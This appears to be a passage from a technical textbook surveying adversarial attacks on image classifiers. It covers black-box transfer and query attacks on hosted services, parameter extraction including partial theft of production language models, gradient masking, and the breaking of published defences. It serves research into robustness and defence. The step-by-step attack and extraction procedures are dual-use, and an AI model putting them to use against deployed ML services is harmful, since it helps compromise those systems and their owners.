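Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate using nothing but labels from the target. Their main target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but never saw its design or parameters. The attack then went as follows:

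1. Collect a few images of the right kind. One set had 150 MNIST test images, and another had 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train the surrogate on these labels.
4. Make a shifted copy of each image by moving every pixel by 0.1, following the sign of the surrogate's derivative for the class the target chose.
5. Add the copies to the set and return to step 2.

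The shifted copies lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels help place its decision boundaries. Surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so after six rounds the 100 drawn digits became 6,400 labelled images.

The surrogate built from MNIST images was only 81.20% accurate, and the one built from drawn images only 67.00%. Yet the MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% and 78.72%, respectively, of the FGSM images computed on them at $\epsilon = 0.3$. About 5 percentage points of each figure would have been errors even without the attack. Once a surrogate is trained, the attacker can use it to make any number of adversarial images without further queries.

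Using logistic regression as the surrogate, Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples. In all three cases, they had set up the target models on their own accounts.

A more accurate surrogate doesn't necessarily produce examples that transfer better. On German road signs, examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two surrogates with 71.42%. The attacker needs a surrogate whose gradient resembles the target's, and test accuracy measures that only indirectly.

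The surrogate's architecture seems to matter more than Papernot and colleagues say. They describe its effect as limited, but across nine surrogate designs used against the same local network at $\epsilon = 0.4$, success ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The best surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and removing the convolutional layers lowered success the most.

Doubling the set at every round soon requires many labels, so they tested a version that, after the first few rounds, makes copies of only a fixed number of randomly chosen images. With 100 starting images, three doubling rounds and then three rounds of 400 copies each, the attacker would need 2,000 labels instead of 6,400. They report that this hardly reduced the surrogate's accuracy.

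The large values of $\epsilon$ make these results look better than they are. The same attack succeeded against the local network only 22.35% of the time at $\epsilon = 0.25$, but 85.22% of the time at $\epsilon = 0.5$. At 0.5, FGSM can turn black and white pixels the same mid-grey, which would erase the digit.

### When transfer works and when it fails

The formula above implies that an attack on one model also works on another if their gradients have the same sign in most components. Networks trained for the same task often have similar gradients, and Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's.

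Training models differently can break this similarity. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compared an ordinary maxout network with a larger one trained on FGSM images. The table gives the error rates at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

| Network that supplied the gradient | Errors by the ordinary network | Errors by the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 40.9% | 17.9% |

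Attacks using the adversarially trained network's gradient fooled the ordinary network less than half as often as attacks using the ordinary network's own gradient. In the other direction, the ordinary network's gradient worked slightly better against the adversarially trained network than that network's own, so the target's gradient isn't always the best one to use for a single-step attack.

In the most extensive comparison of these attacks, *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 30 transfer attacks and 29 attacks that query the target. To study transfer between designs, they used each of 12 ImageNet networks as a surrogate for each of the others. The networks came from four families, two convolutional and two built on transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. Examples transferred well within a family but unevenly between families.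 They transferred readily between ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, and Swin, a transformer family, so a shared type of layer doesn't determine how well examples transfer.

Transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained networks was extremely low. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of network responding to different spatial frequencies, meaning finer or coarser detail. A perturbation computed on one therefore mostly contains detail that the other doesn't respond to.

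More optimisation on the surrogate doesn't always help. Repeated signed steps can fit the perturbation so closely to the surrogate that it fails on other models. Some attacks that use momentum did best with 10 steps and got worse with more, while most other methods levelled off at about 50. To counter this overfitting, attackers resize or otherwise transform the image before computing each gradient, combine several surrogates, or adjust the surrogate's weights. The Bayesian attack, for example, uses many slightly different versions of one surrogate, so the perturbation is less likely to depend on one set of weights.

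The public BlackboxBench leaderboard shows how much success rates depend on the attack method and the target model. The table gives the rates from one series of CIFAR-10 tests that used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNeXt-29 | PyramidNet | Adversarially trained WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated signed steps | 14.2% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 24.1% | 59.7% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
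| Bayesian attack | 87.6% | 98.9% | 64.4% | 5.1% |

All three methods succeeded every time on the ResNet-50 itself, so white-box success is a poor predictor of transfer. On the adversarially trained network, every method in the series scored between 4.0% and 5.1%, so the choice of method made almost no difference.

Targeted attacks transfer worse than untargeted ones. Zheng and colleagues gave them more steps, a larger $\epsilon$ and a loss based on logits, but most methods still often failed to make another model predict the chosen class. Untargeted attacks probably transfer better because they can succeed by crossing the boundary with any other class. A change that lowers two networks' scores for "dog" may raise the score for "aeroplane" in only one of them. Methods that adjust the surrogate narrowed the gap considerably.

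*TransferBench*, published in 2025, argues that earlier tests were too favourable to attackers. It tested attacks that combine several surrogate models, using 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with varied surrogates and some robust targets. The existing methods did not generalise to the harder settings. Attacks that queried the target to refine the perturbation did little or no better than attacks without this refinement.

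### Measuring the gradient with queries

An attacker who can see the target's scores doesn't need a surrogate. On the two-input network from the previous section, the score at (1, 1) is 4. Raising the first input to 1.1 gives 4.3, and raising the second instead gives 4.1. The derivatives are $(4.3 - 4)/0.1 = 3$ and $(4.1 - 4)/0.1 = 1$. The attacker can recover the exact gradient, (3, 1), with three queries and no knowledge of the weights.

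The estimated gradient can be wrong if the attacker changes the input by too much or too little. If the attacker raised the first input by 2, the score would go from 4 to 12 and the estimated derivative would be 4, but the true derivative is 3 at the start and 5 after the first hidden unit switches on. If the service rounded its scores to whole numbers, a very small change might not alter the reported score. For example, 4.3 and 4.1 would both appear as 4, and the gradient would seem to be zero.

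Many services return probabilities rather than logits, but the attacker loses little, because the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For example, probabilities of 0.66 and 0.24 give a difference of about 1.0, which matches the original logits of 2.0 and 1.0. The attacker can therefore compute the margin that Carlini and Wagner used in their objective.

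Estimating a single gradient by finite differences takes 150,529 queries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Ten steps of projected gradient descent would take 1.5 million. Measuring each derivative from both sides is more accurate but doubles the number of queries.

### Fewer queries per gradient

One solution is ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), introduced by Chen, Zhang and colleagues in 2017, which estimates the derivatives for only a small batch of inputs at a time, updates those inputs and moves on to another batch. The survey *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that ZOO uses only the target's outputs, with neither the real gradient nor a surrogate. On large images, ZOO can also search for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarge it to fit. A perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers to choose, about a fiftieth as many as the full photograph.

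Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) grouped inputs and changed each group together. Dividing a 28-by-28-pixel digit into blocks of four pixels reduces the number of queries from 785 to 197, one for each block and one for the original. The attacker loses nothing if all the derivatives in a block have the same sign. If the signs are unrelated, a block of four keeps on average only 37.5% of the effect of a full step, because derivatives with opposite signs cancel. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried changing the image along the directions in which real images vary most.

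Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues adapted for attacks in 2018, change every input at once. The attacker draws $n$ vectors $u_i$ of normally distributed random numbers, queries the target a short distance $\sigma$ away on both sides, and averages the vectors, weighting each by the change in the score $f$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

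A vector that raises the score counts positively and one that lowers it counts negatively. The average points along the true gradient plus some noise, and the noise shrinks as $n$ grows. On a linear model with $d$ weights of equal magnitude, the share of correct signs is roughly

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{d+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

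On the 784-pixel model, the attacker needs to get 76% of the signs right, which takes about 375 random vectors, or 750 queries. That is barely fewer than the 785 queries needed for the exact gradient. With 150,528 inputs, the attacker needs to get only 51.9% of the signs right, which takes about 325 vectors on average, or 650 queries instead of 150,529. The random vectors give a much less accurate gradient, but the attack doesn't need most of the exact gradient's accuracy.

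In practice the attacker takes several steps and repeats the estimate after each one, so later estimates can correct earlier errors. Real networks aren't linear, so these counts only illustrate the saving.

### Searching without a gradient

*Square Attack* (2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. The attacker starts with every pixel changed by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. At each step, the attacker picks a square at a random position, gives it new changes of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and queries the target. The attacker keeps the new square if the margin of the correct class shrinks, and otherwise restores the old one. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

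FGSM also changes each pixel by the full $\epsilon$, apart from clipping, so both methods choose from the same extreme perturbations. But the random search works without measuring how the score responds to small changes in the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed it, noted that black-box attacks of the time often needed too many queries and sometimes succeeded much less often than white-box ones. In untargeted attacks on several ImageNet networks, their method used, on average, between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attacks.

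Zheng and colleagues found it among the strongest attacks that use scores. Attacks that combined scores with a surrogate, such as MCG, did best, reaching high success rates with the fewest queries. This is compatible with the finding in *TransferBench* that queries add little, because the two studies used different baselines. Adding a surrogate to a query attack can help a great deal even if adding queries to a good set of surrogates does not, since the surrogates would account for most of the success in both cases.

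A company can also add a little random noise to each input before classifying it, which blurs the small score differences that these attacks rely on. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this mainly made attacks take more queries. Altering the returned scores to steer the search in the wrong direction reduced success more sharply, but this defence works only against attackers who use the scores.

### When the target returns only a label

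An attacker who sees only the label can't detect a small change in the logit unless the input is near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can switch the label. On the 784-pixel model, moving one pixel by 0.1 changes the logit from 2 to 1.995 or 2.005, and the label stays the same. An attacker who tested every pixel this way would get the same label from all 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel, and learn nothing about the gradient.

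Label-only attacks begin with an image that the target already labels differently from the original, such as a photograph from another class, and bring it closer to the original. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, takes a small random step at a constant distance from the original and then a small step towards it. If the label still differs from the original's, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise tries again. Over many queries, the search follows the decision boundary to a point closer to the original.

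HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), estimates the gradient's direction at the boundary:

1. Draw a line from the misclassified image to the original and keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries reduce it by a factor of 1,024.
2. Push the boundary image slightly in many random directions and record each label, as $+1$ if it is wrong and $-1$ if it is right.
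3. Multiply each direction by its record and take the average. The result points towards the misclassified side.
4. Step in that direction, then return to the first step.

Each label gives only one bit of information, but that bit is useful at the boundary. On the 784-pixel model, getting 76% of the signs right takes about 590 random pushes, compared with 375 when the attacker sees exact scores. The attacker must repeat the measurement at every new boundary point, which accounts for most of the queries.

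Later methods improved on both. Zheng and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack and other early methods had low success rates and needed many queries. QEBA and PSBA follow HopSkipJump's procedure but draw the pushes from a smaller set of directions, and they needed fewer queries. The Sign Flip Attack (SFA) and RayS search directly for a good pattern of signs. CISA performed best overall among the label-only attacks.

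### Access, queries and success

Zheng and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 queries per image in untargeted attacks. They raised the limit to 100,000 for targeted attacks because most methods could not produce even one adversarial example with 10,000. The table lists some of their results with the others in this section. The rows differ in datasets, perturbation sizes and targets, so they show what attackers have achieved with each kind of access but do not rank the methods.

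| Access | Test | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, to train a surrogate | Papernot and colleagues: MetaMind digits, $\epsilon = 0.3$, 100 drawn digits | 6,400 in total | 78.72% |
| Surrogate only | BlackboxBench: Bayesian attack on PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 64.4% |
| Surrogate only | BlackboxBench: Bayesian attack on an adversarially trained WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 5.1% |
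| Scores | Zheng and colleagues: $\epsilon = 1/255$ | Limited per image | At most 31% |
| Scores | Zheng and colleagues: $\epsilon = 32/255$ | Limited per image | 79% for NES, 100% for the other methods |
| Labels | Zheng and colleagues: targeted, defended ImageNet networks, SFA and RayS | Up to 100,000 per image | Over 70% |
| Labels | Zheng and colleagues: the same test, QEBA and PSBA | Up to 100,000 per image | About 40% |

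The size of the perturbation has a large effect. At $\epsilon = 1/255$, even the best score-based methods succeeded on fewer than a third of the images, while at 32/255 nearly every method succeeded every time. Small images were also harder to attack than large ones, as expected from the sign calculation.

Black-box attacks that succeed in the laboratory may not work as well on commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, notes that recent studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It tested attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective than published results suggest. It attributes the difference to several common research mistakes that make black-box attacks look more efficient than they are.

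### Recovering the parameters

An attacker with enough queries may be able to recover the network itself and then compute exact gradients. For example, suppose the attacker knows that the two-input network has two hidden ReLU units and no biases, and that only one of the units switches on or off between the inputs (1, 1) and (3, 1).

Three queries near each point give the gradients (3, 1) and (5, −3). As in the method of Milli and colleagues, the difference, (2, −4), belongs to the unit that switched. But the attacker can't yet tell whether that unit switched on or off. Two networks fit all six scores:

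$$\max(0,\,2x_1 - 4x_2) + \max(0,\,3x_1 + x_2)$$

and

$$\max(0,\,-2x_1 + 4x_2) + \max(0,\,5x_1 - 3x_2).$$

At (−1, −1) the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. The target returns 2, so the first is right, and the attacker has recovered the whole function with seven queries. The attacker can now compute the gradient anywhere without querying the target again, as in the white-box case.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov applied this idea to trained networks. They recovered an MNIST network with about 100,000 parameters using roughly 3 million queries, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003. At that precision, the copy works as well as the original for computing attacks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) later introduced an efficient way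 to determine the signs in deeper networks and demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, that the network consists of fully connected layers with ReLU units, and that the target returns scores at very high precision. Rounded scores would hide the exact points where units switch. The attack also needs many queries, although only once per network. Three million queries would be enough for 300 untargeted attacks on single images, even if each used the maximum number of queries that Zheng and colleagues allowed.

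Researchers have extracted only parts of commercial language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for less than $20 in queries. An attacker still can't compute the input gradient without the earlier layers.

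## When does full access still give a misleading gradient?

An attacker who has every parameter can compute the exact input gradient, but this gradient only describes how the loss responds to very small changes around one input. It can be zero, or point the wrong way, even when an adversarial example lies well within the allowed distance. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients stop leading to adversarial examples that still exist. It can make a weak defence look strong, because attacks using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD) will fail to find those examples.

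### How a boundary can hide from the gradient

A classifier takes a single pixel $x$, with the value 0.5, and gives the right label as long as the score $0.62 - x$ is positive. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the attacker can brighten the pixel to 0.7, where the score is −0.08 and the label is wrong. The slope at 0.5 is −1, so an attacker who follows the gradient changes the pixel in the right direction, by brightening it. The table shows four changes to this classifier that spoil the slope but leave the label at 0.7 wrong.

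| Classifier | Slope at 0.5 | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −0.08 |
| Saturated: multiplies the score by 1,000 and converts it to a probability | 0 (slope of the loss, as computed) | −80 |
| Rounded: rounds $x$ to one decimal place first | 0 | −0.08 |
| Random: adds $0.02\sin(200x + u)$, with a new random $u$ in each run | Between −5 and 3 | Between −0.10 and −0.06 |
| Rippled: adds $0.02\sin(200(x - 0.5))$ | 3 | −0.065 |

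In the saturated classifier, the score of 0.12 becomes a logit of 120, and the wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-52}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a number that small, so the computer stores 0. The loss gradient and its sign are then exactly 0, so FGSM returns the original image. Rounding also makes the slope 0, although the label changes as soon as $x$ passes 0.65.

With the random classifier, the slope from a single run has the wrong sign 42% of the time. The average slope is still −1, and averaging 100 runs almost always gives the right sign.

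The ripple changes the score by at most 0.02, but it is steep enough to make the slope at 0.5 positive. An FGSM attacker therefore darkens the pixel to 0.3, where the label is still right, even though every value above 0.64 gives the wrong label. Very small steps don't help, because the search gets stuck in a dip in the score at 0.493.

Some defences run an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it, which can also make the gradient too small or too large to be much use to an attacker. If each of 100 repetitions multiplies the derivative by 0.5, the result is about $10^{-30}$, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, the result is about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

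### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. The developer trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant $T$, such as 100, then trains a second network in the same way, using the first network's probabilities as labels. The developer sets $T$ back to 1 when deploying the second network. On MNIST, the defence cut the success rate of the saliency map attack from about 95% to 0.5%.

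Carlini and Wagner explained why defensive distillation blocked the saliency map attack in its original test. Training divides the logits by a temperature $T$, so the network has to make them about $T$ times larger than usual to give confident answers. They stay that large when $T$ returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With $T = 100$, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 would become 200, 100 and 10, and the first class's probability would round to exactly 1. The attack differentiated these probabilities, so the gradients it used were almost zero.

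The difference between two logits doesn't saturate. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses this difference as its objective, and it succeeded on every image they tried, whether or not the network had been trained with distillation.

A poor choice of loss can also mislead an attacker when nothing in the network has saturated, because a higher cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a wrong label. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues found 190 images on which PGD failed and a margin attack succeeded, although PGD had reached a higher loss on average. They put the rate of such failures at 1.5% to 3%. Like gradient masking, these failures make the network seem more robust than it is, but they differ from masking because the gradient correctly shows how to raise the loss.

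### Training on single-step examples

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the results correctly. In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean image and its FGSM copy equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(\theta,\, x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\, y\big).$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recomputed the perturbation as the parameters changed during training. The maxout network in the previous section had an error rate of 17.9% on FGSM images with this training, compared with 89.4% with ordinary training.

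This was a large improvement against FGSM, but later work showed that a network can learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust. Kurakin and colleagues found that some networks trained this way classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is simple and predictable enough for the network to infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended computing the perturbation without the correct label, for example by aiming at the least likely class.

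Tramèr and colleagues found that the network can also lower its training loss by learning a loss surface that curves sharply near each image, like the ripple above. A single step then no longer finds a harmful direction, and the training loss falls because the attack has become weak. They found that such networks remained vulnerable to perturbations computed on other models, and to FGSM applied after a small random shift.

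The most dramatic form is catastrophic overfitting, which Wong, Rice and Kolter described in *Fast is better than free*. During training with single-step attacks, a network's accuracy against PGD can suddenly fall to almost zero while its accuracy against FGSM stays high. FGSM moves each pixel by the full $\epsilon$, apart from clipping, so the network never trains on the points in between. In the one-pixel example, a network could learn to classify the image correctly at 0.5 and 0.7 but incorrectly at 0.6. Wong and colleagues reduced the problem with a random start, and stopped training when accuracy against PGD collapsed.

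Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, and You and Lee (2025) review several in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*. FGSM-CKPT tries several step lengths, FGSM-GA trains the network to have similar gradients at an image and at a random point nearby, and N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and omits the clipping.

You and Lee's own method changes the training loss instead of the attack. If $z$ and $z'$ are the logits before and after the perturbation, then

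$$J(z') \le J(z) + (z' - z)\cdot\nabla_z J(z) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|z' - z\|_2^2.$$

For example, if the first class is correct and an attack moves the logits from (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) to (1.5, 1.5, 0.1), the loss rises from 0.42 to 0.81, and the right-hand side is 0.83. Training on the right-hand side penalises any large change in the logits. You and Lee expect this to flatten the loss surface around each image.

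The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. PGD here means 50 steps from each of ten random starts, and AutoAttack is a stronger set of attacks.

| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 94.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 0.86 | 84.32% | 44.66% | 43.34% |
| N-FGSM | 0.58 | 81.21% | 47.36% | 45.17% |
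| N-FGSM with the new loss | 0.70 | 80.76% | 49.60% | 47.00% |
| Ten-step PGD | 2.34 | 81.53% | 51.82% | 48.33% |
| Ten-step PGD with the new loss | 2.64 | 80.24% | 53.39% | 49.91% |

Single-step training now comes within a few percentage points of PGD training in much less time. But You and Lee kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on a validation set, so their table would not show if a network collapsed late in training. The new loss also lowered the accuracy under AutoAttack of networks trained using FGSM with a random start, from 43.34% to 38.48%. You and Lee attribute this to the poor quality of the adversarial examples this method produces.

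### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018, developers commonly tested their defences with multi-step white-box attacks, and several defences seemed to pass. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine of them, all from papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Each paper claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits used in the original papers.

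Their main technique for non-differentiable steps is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the non-differentiable step with a similar function that has a useful derivative. If the step returns something close to its input, as rounding and JPEG compression do, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1.

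BPDA works on the two-input network from the section on architecture and parameters. When the system rounded its inputs first, both derivatives at (3.2, 1.1) were 0. BPDA instead uses the network's gradient at the rounded point (3, 1), which is (5, −3). The derivative for the first input is positive, so the attacker lowers that input to 2.4, which reduces the score from 12 to 7.

Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker has to keep the real step on the forward pass and use the replacement only on the backward pass. Using the replacement on both passes worked much less well against one defence and not at all against another. An attacker who does this is targeting a different system, and the real one may not make the same mistakes.

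Thermometer encoding needed a less obvious replacement. This defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. An arbitrarily small change usually alters none of the digits, so the derivative is 0. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with the amount by which the pixel exceeds that digit's threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. This ramp has a slope of 1 wherever the digit is 1. (Their paper says that rounding the ramp down gives the digits, but it has to be rounding up.)

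For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation of the image. One defence enlarged each photograph by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, which gives about 12,500 combinations. Its inventors tested an attack on a small fixed set of combinations and thought that covering many more would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step instead, so they never had to list them all. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, its accuracy fell to 0%.

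The table compares some of the original claims with Athalye and colleagues' results. The datasets and perturbation limits differ between rows.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Compression, image quilting and similar changes | Over 60% for the best | 0% | BPDA, EOT or both |
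| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

A fifth defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in the network. Its inventors had tested it only with a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, added up ten random gradients at each one, and corrected a division by numbers close to 0 reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.031.

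Defense-GAN was the one defence that the attacks only partly broke. It replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce, then classifies the replacement. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples by searching among the generator's own images, where the gradient is well behaved. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged and misclassify them, but the real one finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors disturb the perturbation. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

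The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD training of Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\epsilon$ of 0.031, close to what they had claimed. Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend did not make it more robust. Adding thermometer encoding made it less robust, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding.

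### Testing for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|
| One step succeeds more often than many | The repeated search is probably stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Some images survive even with no limit on the perturbation | The attacker could swap in an image of another class |
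| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses | The examples exist and the search should have found them |
| A much larger $\epsilon$ hardly raises the success rate | More room should give the attacker many more options |

The original thermometer encoding results already showed one of these signs. The defended network kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples computed on a different network. The effect was weaker in the 2014 maxout results, where the ordinary network's gradient worked slightly better against the adversarially trained network than that network's own gradient did.

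*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high accuracy under white-box attack is strong evidence of gradient masking if accuracy under black-box attack is low, and indicates a mixture of masking and real robustness if black-box accuracy is fair.

Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a network is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as a complete test, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Random sampling that finds no adversarial example is especially weak evidence of robustness. It would find one within a few tries in the rippled one-pixel example, but it almost never does on an image with thousands of pixels, even when the network is undefended.

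A more direct check is to attack in several ways and count an image as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool half of the images, but different halves, the network's accuracy is 0%, not 50%. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, standardises this approach with four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with the difference of logits ratio, which doesn't change when a network multiplies all its logits by a constant.
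- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the nearest decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradient at all.

The logit ratio deals with the kind of saturation that defensive distillation caused, and Square Attack can succeed even if every derivative is zero. But the four attacks are fixed in advance rather than tailored to a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. They also object to limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps, because in their view a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the network more robust.

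RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its entry rules exclude networks that have input gradients that are generally zero, give random outputs, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. These properties match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues described. According to the paper *RobustBench*, the organisers also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as possibly too high.

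The leaderboard's software documentation lists an accuracy of 59.53% for a 2019 model on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. In 2024, a method called MeanSparse raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%, which means the network still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under AutoAttack.

### Does reinforcement learning make a classifier robust?

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports a large gain against PGD from a new training method, and its tests are detailed enough to check that gain for masking. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (not the group behind the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack) compared image classifiers trained in the usual way with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the network samples a class from its predicted probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the class is right and 0 otherwise.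 Half the time, the training program picks the class completely at random instead. Zou and colleagues also combined each type of training with adversarial training, using FGSM at 3/255.

The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement learning, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit of 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
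| PGD, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| AutoAttack, after Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
| Examples from the ordinary network, L2 limit of 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |

Without adversarial training, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 51 percentage points against L2 PGD but by less than 3 points against every other attack in the table. Examples computed on the ordinary network reduced the accuracy of the network trained with reinforcement learning to 8.29%, while examples computed with its own gradients left it at 48.84%. The black-box attack therefore lowered accuracy about 40 points further than the white-box attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

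The L-infinity results show how badly L2 PGD failed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of at most $\tfrac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072}$, or 3.48. L-infinity PGD with a limit of 16/255 reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 4.18%. The network's real accuracy at an L2 limit of 3.5 therefore can't be higher than 4.18%, but L2 PGD measured it as 65.52%.

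L2 PGD was also weak against some ordinary networks. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at the L2 limit of 7.0, and Zou and colleagues attribute this to its architecture. But You and Lee's ordinary ResNet-18 had 0.00% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which restricts the perturbation's L2 size to at most 1.74. They trained their network differently, but the large gap still suggests that much of the apparent robustness comes from the weakness of the L2 attack rather than from the architecture.

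Zou and colleagues investigated why PGD fails. During the attack, successive gradients of the ordinary network had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity fell to about −0.2, so consecutive steps partly undid each other, and the gradients were much smaller. These measurements help explain the failure, but they can't show whether a network is robust. Durgule found gradients that turned almost at right angles in an adversarially trained network that did resist PGD. Zou and colleagues also prove that small gradients and inconsistent steps limit a PGD run's progress, but the proof applies only to the path that run takes, and a different attack can take another path.

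Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning alone doesn't remove adversarial examples and only makes them harder to find. They still see a practical benefit, since many people test with PGD and an attacker would need a better method. But that method can be as simple as training an ordinary network on the same data, creating adversarial examples for it, and using them against the original model.

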